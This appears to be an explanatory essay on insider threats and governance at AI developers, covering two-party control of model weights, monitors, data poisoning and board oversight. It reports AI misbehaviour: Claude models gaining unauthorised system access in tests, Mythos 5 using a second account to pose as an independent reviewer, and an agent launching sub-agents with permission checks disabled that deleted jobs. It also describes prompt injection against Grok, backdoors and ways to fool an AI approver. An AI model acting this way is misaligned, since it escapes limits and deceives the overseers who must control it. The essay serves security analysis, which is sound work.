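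In November 2025 Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had tricked the chatbot. The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* objects that many of the questions were open-ended. Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* reports that xAI changed the prompt again to limit Grok's use of old posts by Musk and xAI. The line added to the prompt in July had evidently not removed the model's tendency to favour its owner.

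In August 2026, Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the chatbot attributed this to a prompt injection, which is text from outside that a model mistakes for instructions. Grok's account of its own failure is weak evidence, but prompt injection is a real danger. In February 2025, a user posted a nonsense word on X with disguised instructions, and Grok then answered anyone who used that word with a haiku about an AI company. Strangers could therefore influence Grok's answers without access to xAI's systems, and reviewing employees' edits would not stop them.

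Outside assessments of xAI have worsened. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded by seven independent experts, gave the company an F and moved it from fourth place to seventh. The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, stopped reviewing edits in April without telling anyone, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Grokipedia is a separate product from Grok, but the example shows that a company can stop checking changes without announcing it.

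A former xAI engineer also alleges that the company fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). If the allegation is true, an employee asked to approve a prompt change would have good reason to fear being fired for objecting.

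## Access to model weights: the NSA after Snowden and AI developers

xAI could undo the edits to Grok's prompt within hours. A developer can't undo the copying of its model's weights, so it has to control who can reach them before anything goes wrong. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, faced a similar problem in 2013, when one of its own system administrators took a vast number of its secrets.

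Edward Snowden was a contractor who ran NSA computer systems in Hawaii. He had passed the screening for a top secret clearance, and like other administrators he had passwords that could bypass the protections that restricted ordinary users. Defense Department auditors estimated that he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. His job included transferring large amounts of data, so the theft probably looked like ordinary work. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, admitted that no red flags had gone up, according to Rappler.

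Alexander responded with a "two-man rule". Under it, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, according to Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Server rooms would stay locked, and only a team of two could enter. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

Two-person control would also be expensive. Schneier on Security's *Protecting Against Leakers* estimates that it can double personnel costs, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators. Giving each one a full-time partner would take about 1,000 more people, but Alexander also planned to cut the number of administrators by 90 percent, after which it would take only about 100.

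### What the auditors found in 2016

Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. The inspector general's report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until June 2017, when a redacted version came out after a Freedom of Information Act request (Government Executive, 2017).

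The NSA had drawn up 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The auditors examined seven that they considered especially important for controlling people with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires:

| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Done |
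| Count administrators and remove access they did not need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

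The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of them. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Even if two people entered together, either could have tampered with a machine in an open rack while the other looked away. A guarded door also doesn't stop an administrator from copying files over the network. Monitoring could have caught such copying, but the NSA had not fully introduced it.

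The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went badly. It did not know how many there had been before the leak, because it had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet it no longer had. In 2013 it removed some users' privileged access and made them reapply. It reported this as a reduction, although the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to re-enrol. The list of people allowed to use removable media had also become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials counted the effort to reduce that group as complete when fewer people applied for permission than they had guessed, but the number with permission rose for the next 12 months.

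The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said it had acted quickly in an emergency. It also asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to reword a sentence saying that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks. The Inspector General refused. It accepted that the situation had been fluid, but said that the NSA still needed a strategy and a way to measure whether each step had worked.

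The auditors did not choose the four sites at random, so the result of three out of four can't be generalized to the whole agency. It is still a poor result three years after the leak, at an agency with a large budget and strong reasons to prevent another. The auditors found the unlocked racks by visiting the sites, while Congress had only the NSA's own count of finished measures.

### How a request for the weights works

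Anthropic proposed two-party control for frontier models in its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of the company's model Claude Opus 4, described a working version. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for a set of stronger protections, which included more than 100 new security controls. At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related jobs.

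Suppose that an engineer needs access to the weights to fix a fault. The process has five steps:

1. The engineer requests access and proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that someone who has only stolen a password won't have.
2. The engineer gives a reason.
3. A second person approves the request when it is made, so an old approval is no use.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.
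5. The company logs security events centrally, and software looks for suspicious activity.

The time limit greatly reduces how long each engineer can reach the weights. An engineer with permanent access could reach them during all 8,760 hours of a year. One who gets approval 20 times a year, for two hours each time, has access for 40 hours, less than 0.5 percent of the year. A thief who takes over the account at a random moment will probably find that it has no access, and will then have to persuade a second person to approve it.

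Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", which makes them slow to steal. Suppose that a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second. A full copy would take

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes a second = 200,000 seconds

or about 56 hours. In a two-hour approval window, a thief could take less than 4 percent of the file. These figures are only for illustration, since Anthropic doesn't publish its limit and called the control "preliminary" in 2025. A compressed copy, like the one that leaked from Mistral, would also leave faster.

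The second person's contribution is harder to judge. In its 2025 description, Anthropic didn't specify who may approve a request, whether the engineer can choose the approver, or what the approver has to check. In February 2026 the company redacted part of the passage on this control for safety reasons. It may have good answers to all three questions. But if the engineer can ask a friend who has already approved 50 honest requests that month, the approval could become as routine as the nurses' double-checks.

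Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still listed two-party approval among ten main controls, but the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of weak points would help a thief, but the redactions also leave outsiders with little more information than Congress had in 2015.

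### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic distinguishes basic insiders, who have no permanent or time-limited access to the systems that process model weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access. ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights from basic insiders, but not from sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a hostile state.

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it describes a person's access, not their skill. It includes a new engineer who may file a request but excludes an expert hacker in the marketing department, who counts as a basic insider unless a foreign state has recruited them.

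Everyone who can use the two-party system is by definition a sophisticated insider. The system probably hinders them, since each needs a second person's approval. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections would stop them, and they are the employees best placed to steal the weights.

The company introduced this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. One participant in a later online discussion pointed out that criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers may not be able to stop a criminal using an engineer's account. The physical key, the second approval and the time limit all help, because the criminal has to defeat them without the engineer's cooperation. They help less if the criminal can write a convincing request from the engineer's account.

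Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep improving its protection against sophisticated insiders, but these insiders were still out of scope in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the company said that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

### The cloud companies' staff

Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies also build competing models, Amazon on a smaller scale, so their staff have an unusual combination of opportunity and motive.

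Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued there that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to take the weights, he argued, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably extract the weights. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also said that Anthropic's decision to use these data centres was not especially reckless, but he questioned whether its written commitments meant anything.

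Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Anthropic's 2025 report also requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope, because people with authorised access at partner companies counted as insiders. He doubted that executives would approve such a theft, and said his main concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups.

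Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He thought the broader reading could exempt two or three thousand people, whereas readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, and said he would push for clearer wording.

Another commenter defended the cloud companies. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that none of its own operators can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that someone with enough time alone with the hardware has historically been able to break into most systems. He noted that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, and that most of the measures it described were not yet standard.

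Habryka has the stronger argument about wording, because a reader of the 2025 policy could hardly have guessed that a Google executive might count as an Anthropic insider. Karnofsky is probably right that such a theft is unlikely for now, since it would be a serious crime with many potential witnesses. But a developer's two-party rule covers only access through its own approval system. The security of a copy on another company's machine also depends on that company's staff and hardware design.

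### Other developers and RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a common scale for comparing developers. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
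| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups but not against the insiders with the most access, so it sets a lower standard for insider threats than RAND's third level. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity* that the work of putting RAND's framework into practice is unfinished.

OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, in which access to storage containing model weights needs approval from more than one person and the permission expires. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework also requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND's second security level for models that could give significant help with biological weapons, and the third or fourth for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

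These are statements of policy, and the NSA's experience is a good reason not to assume that developers follow them in practice. An outside team would get much better evidence by asking for the weights under false pretences and counting how often a second person approved the request.

### Three insider cases

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. According to prosecutors, Ding copied text into a notes program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped to avoid detection. They also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that the door records would show Ding there while Ding was in China. The colleague may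 have thought this was a harmless favour.

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, in August 2025. It alleged that Li had taken confidential information about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. This is a civil suit, and the claims in it are xAI's allegations.

The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room was arrested on 9 October 2026 and has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

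None of the three cases is known to have involved copying a frontier model's weights. This could mean that the controls on weights work, that documents and conversations are easier to take, or that nobody has noticed a successful theft. Two-party authorization for weights would not have prevented any of the three alleged acts. A rival who learns how a company trains its models may be able to build something similar, although this takes far more time and money than running a stolen copy.

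### Misuse without copying the weights

Two-party authorization for the weights never comes into play when someone misuses a model that they are entitled to run.

Anthropic discovered a large gap of this kind in 2026. It uses classifiers, which are separate AI models, to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the August report.

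Only the outside firms that supplied the contractors had vetted them. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody saw a warning. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate safety tests, and the company found no sign of worrying misuse in them. That is fairly reassuring, though the search could find only misuse that appeared in the kept transcripts and that the second model recognised.

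In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that gave them unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable hacking models in existence. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights, but the contractors had already been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

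Monitoring has to do most of the work against this kind of misuse, and its coverage is uneven. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was checking every response from some common agent tools, but only 0.2 percent of certain other internal traffic. If the sampling is random, a person who makes 100 harmful requests through the second route has a chance of

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

that the monitor will look at even one of them. Keeping records of everything would at least let investigators go back later. An insider who expects this may be deterred, but someone who plans to leave the country next week may not care.

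Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators separate counts of the employees and contractors who can run an internal model, train it further, copy its weights, or use a version with reduced safety filters. They also want the counts to include people who can access the weights of retired models, which may still be dangerous. These figures would take little effort to produce. A company that can't produce them has the same problem the NSA had with its missing spreadsheet.

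### Changes to what a model learns

Tampering with a model's training changes the version that everyone uses, whereas stealing a copy leaves the original unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne call protection against tampering "integrity" and protection against theft "confidentiality". They argue that companies and governments have neglected integrity.

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should reveal sabotage, but subversion can be much harder to find. Its simplest form is a general political slant, which standard tests can usually detect. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. The most worrying form is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests. A model with a sophisticated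 secret loyalty would look for its own opportunities and would not need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities this requires but may acquire them soon.

An attacker may need very little bad data to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Frontier models are much larger, so the result may not carry over exactly.

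Suppose that a training set contains a billion documents, of which 250 are malicious. A second person who reads a million of them at random will come across at least one with a probability of only

1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^1,000,000 ≈ 22 percent

and would still have to recognise it. Reading a million documents is far beyond any human reviewer. A second approver would do better to check where each batch of data came from, who added it and whether anyone has changed it since.

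Banerjee and Aarne propose four defences that could work together:

- Secure the systems used for training, with strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and a program for detecting insiders.
- Filter the training data and keep records of its origin.
- Test the finished model for suspicious behaviour, and examine its weights for signs of tampering.
- Monitor the model in use and block harmful actions, on the assumption that the other three may have failed.

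The first two do the most to stop an insider, but the people who run the filters may also know how to get past them. The third provides a check independent of the training team if different people do the testing. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may easily miss a backdoor, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. The fourth matters most for the actions that would do the greatest damage.

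Companies could also apply two-party authorization to training. Anthropic already requires extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that hold model weights or security systems. It also requires cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and makes named teams responsible for the most important parts. The same rules would suit training data and reward code. A second reviewer who understood the code might have caught the reversed reward in the 2019 experiment on human preferences.

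### Proposals for outside checks

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend four steps for the US government. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI developers' systems, and private security companies would try to poison frontier models. The government's standards institute would write voluntary security guidance. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for developers and security agencies to share threat information. Government research agencies would fund work on detecting subverted models, securing training systems and controlling AI agents.

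The test attacks are the most useful of these because they would show whether a safeguard works. Voluntary guidance is easier to introduce, but a company racing its competitors can ignore the expensive parts.

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report evidence on whether an insider has the means, motive, and opportunity to cause harm. Evidence on motive would include background checks and the number of people flagged as a concern. Evidence on opportunity would include multi-party authorization for sensitive operations, and tests that simulate a break-in by an insider with help from a foreign intelligence service. A developer would report at least every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermined its earlier case that a model was safe to use internally. Each report would have to include the best arguments against its own conclusions.

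Delaney and colleagues would put the details about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since a public description of the safeguards could guide a thief. This is a sensible compromise, but, as they acknowledge, it works only if the regulator has staff who can understand and question the annex. Current laws require less. California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard for the safeguards. The European Union's code of practice goes further and calls for signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage "carried out by models".

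### Whether an AI can be the second party

Anthropic already uses its Claude models to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This saves time, and the company is unlikely to stop as AI writes more of its code. Developers may also want to let an AI approve requests for the weights, because it is available at 3 am, reads the whole request every time and can't be coerced by threats against its family.

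It might also be more careful than a person. Anthropic's February report describes how employees approve commands before its coding agent runs them. The company found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without approval.

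Anthropic therefore has a second model supervise the first. In February, this supervisor checked at least 10 percent of the agent's code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. In a pilot test, it caught 91 percent of 187 subtle simulated attacks, and it did slightly better on two smaller sets. Older and weaker models generated much of the test material, so a newer model trying to avoid detection might evade the supervisor more often.

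The supervisor examines an agent's earlier actions as well as the latest one. If it runs on a random 10 percent of actions, and a harmful act comes 20 actions before the end of a task, the chance that it looks at that act at least once is

1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 89 percent

For a harmful act at the very end, the chance is only 10 percent. Either way, the supervisor checks after the act has happened. That may be good enough for a bad code change, which someone can reverse, but it is too late if someone has copied the weights.

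An AI that had to approve each request in advance would avoid this delay. Suppose a tired human approver misses 30 percent of bad requests and an AI misses 9 percent. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7 percent of bad requests get through.

But an insider with access to the same model can privately try a thousand versions of a false request and submit the one that works, in which case the 9 percent means very little. The insider can't do this with a human colleague, who may become suspicious after the second attempt. An insider who can edit the approving model's prompt, as an employee did with Grok's, doesn't need to rehearse, because that person would control both the request and the approval.

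The AI can also be the insider. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during tests with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach the internet. If one Claude model asks for the weights and another approves the request, a flaw from their shared training could affect both. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer.

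Permissions can also pass from one agent to another without anyone intending it. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive contents. Following leftover instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring did not cover that employee's agents. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

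Delaney and colleagues say that if AI models carry out part of a security control, the developer should assess how capable and trustworthy those models are. A stricter rule makes sense for access to weights. An AI should be able to refuse a request or pass it to a security team, but its approval shouldn't replace a person's, because the developer could permanently lose control of the model after a mistaken approval, whereas a mistaken refusal only delays work by a few hours.

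An engineer also shouldn't be able to approve a request from their own agent, because only one person would be involved even though two accounts were used. The approver should be someone who doesn't direct the agent, and could check the stated reason against the fault report that made the access necessary.

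## Who can overrule the head of an AI company

Requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights restrains engineers more than it restrains the chief executive, who can usually change the rule or replace the people who enforce it. A check on the chief executive has to come from people the chief executive can't dismiss. OpenAI's founders were arguing about this in 2017, five years before the company released ChatGPT.

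### The founders' emails

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. By mid-2017 the founders had decided that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, and began negotiating over a for-profit company. In September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly.

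Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, objected in an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He warned that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. But he thought it was a bad idea to respond with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead.

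Sutskever had doubts about Altman too. He asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and wrote that he and Brockman had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the talks. Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own influence, so their advice was not impartial. Musk replied that he had had enough, and left the board in February 2018. Altman became chief executive in 2019.

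The emails became public because Musk sued. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure and $150 billion in damages, to be paid to a charitable trust. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts (Ruwitch, 2026).

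On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the jury did not reject Musk's argument on its merits. The case therefore left open whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The lawsuit was also a very slow check on them, ending more than eight years after the dispute began.

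### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board still controlled the whole organization, including its business. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors had no vote. That June, Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. That autumn Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

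On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman in a video call. They also took Brockman off the board but said he could keep his job. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed. In its announcement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

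On Saturday another executive told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or any problem with safety or finances. This ruled out the reasons that might have persuaded staff to accept the dismissal. Investors began pressing for Altman's return.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who was trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

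By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board to reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. One signatory was Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he deeply regretted it.

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 21 November that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

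### Why a legal power failed

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman. But they could not make the staff work for his successor, and the company was worth little without them. The dismissal also put in doubt employees' upcoming sale of some of their shares, in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they could leave without losing their income.

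Microsoft also owned the data centres that OpenAI relied on and had a licence to much of its technology. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, the same people might have built the same models at Microsoft, without a non-profit board above them. This was a common-cause failure, because the board needed the staff, the investors and the company's main supplier, and all of them wanted Altman back.

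The reversal may have defeated a check that was working. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. If Toner was right, the board could not properly supervise Altman, and the directors used their power for its intended purpose when they removed him. People with a large financial interest then overturned that decision within five days.

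The other reading is that the staff corrected a poor decision. The directors had not prepared their main partner or found a successor who would stay on their side, and they never properly explained their decision. Some of their evidence was second-hand. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit, that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

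Both readings may be partly right. The outside directors had serious grounds for distrust and handled the dismissal badly. A fuller explanation would probably have won over some of the staff, but the pending share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them reasons to oppose the dismissal.

### OpenAI since the 2025 reorganisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It abandoned the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the business, compared with Microsoft's 27 percent. The foundation still controls the business because it appoints all the directors and can remove them at any time.

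The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. OpenAI made commitments about the committee to both attorneys general, so the committee would be hard to abolish quietly. Altman left the committee in September 2024. On questions of safety or security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits.

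This power is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman. The committee can hold back one model for a month without forcing hundreds of employees to choose between the committee and their chief executive. It is unclear whether the committee has ever done so. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, citing confidentiality.

The Foundation is less independent of the business than it looks. At the time of the reorganisation, nearly all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The exception was Kolter, who attends the business's board meetings as an observer. If the business's directors approve something unwise, most of the people who can remove them will be those same directors.

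### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust two months before Altman's dismissal. The trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

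The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Jason Matheny of RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Shah chaired the group, and Matheny and Christiano left within the first year. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined in January 2026. The trustees have chosen directors including the software executive Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board.

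Critics have doubted both the Trust's independence and its power. Several of the first trustees came from the effective altruism movement, to which some of Anthropic's leaders had close ties. The trustees were slow to act, and by mid-2024 they had chosen only one director, although they were entitled to choose more. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic did not disclose how large that majority must be when it announced the arrangement.

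Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, pointed out in 2024 that directors elected by the Trust still owe duties to shareholders. Some people took this to mean that these directors could not dismiss the chief executive if doing so would cost shareholders a lot of money. That probably overstates the limit on them, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. They could defend such a dismissal if they had decided on it carefully.

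The Trust's majority on the board has not faced a test like OpenAI's. Those directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but they too would need the staff to stay and the cloud companies to keep supplying computing power.

### Who decides under Anthropic's policy

The Trust also has a role in decisions about particular models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company revised it five times between February and July. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

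The policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, which resembles a two-person rule. But it doesn't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least one board member must be able to receive reports about the officer. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive.

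The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report in one situation, when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The rule gives the board and the Trust each a veto over the argument a company in a race is most likely to use. But it applies only if someone decides that the argument played a "major role", and the policy doesn't give that decision to the Trust.

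The 2026 revisions changed who else can examine the reports:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Outside review becomes compulsory for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model |
| 29 April | The Trust can request an outside review, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
| 8 July | At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report; previously all staff with regular clearance did |

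A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The Trust's right to request a review matters because it doesn't depend on the company's view of its own model.

Anthropic said it made the July change because the company had grown and needed to protect some very sensitive information. Staff outside the group still get a version with few redactions. Limiting access makes theft and leaks less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice that a public report is misleading. A group of two hundred still has many potential objectors, provided the company doesn't choose them for their loyalty.

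In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assessed the February version for the research organisation GovAI. They regretted that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and said the company would effectively be "grading its own homework". On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company might not keep. They also suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a set level of capability. This would be a small burden for a company that already has a functioning board, but the July version still doesn't include it.

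Anthropic itself recommends stricter controls for the whole industry once AI can automate research. These would stop any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on using models. But Anthropic lists them among the measures it can't promise to adopt alone.

### Founders who control the votes

At some companies no board can overrule the founder for long. Most of Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, while the shares that ordinary investors buy carry one. Suppose that a founder owns 14 of every 100 shares, all with ten votes. The founder's share of the votes is

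140 ÷ (140 + 86) ≈ 62 percent

Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of Meta's shareholder votes in 2025. Meta's directors can argue with him, but he can replace them at the next annual meeting. His votes have no time limit, whereas a US president, who has sole authority over nuclear weapons, has to leave office after two terms.

Musk is in a similar position. xAI merged with SpaceX, his rocket company, according to The Next Web. Filings with the US communications regulator from before the merger show that Musk held nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes. xAI was once a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, but it gave up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes, so neither has a majority without the other.

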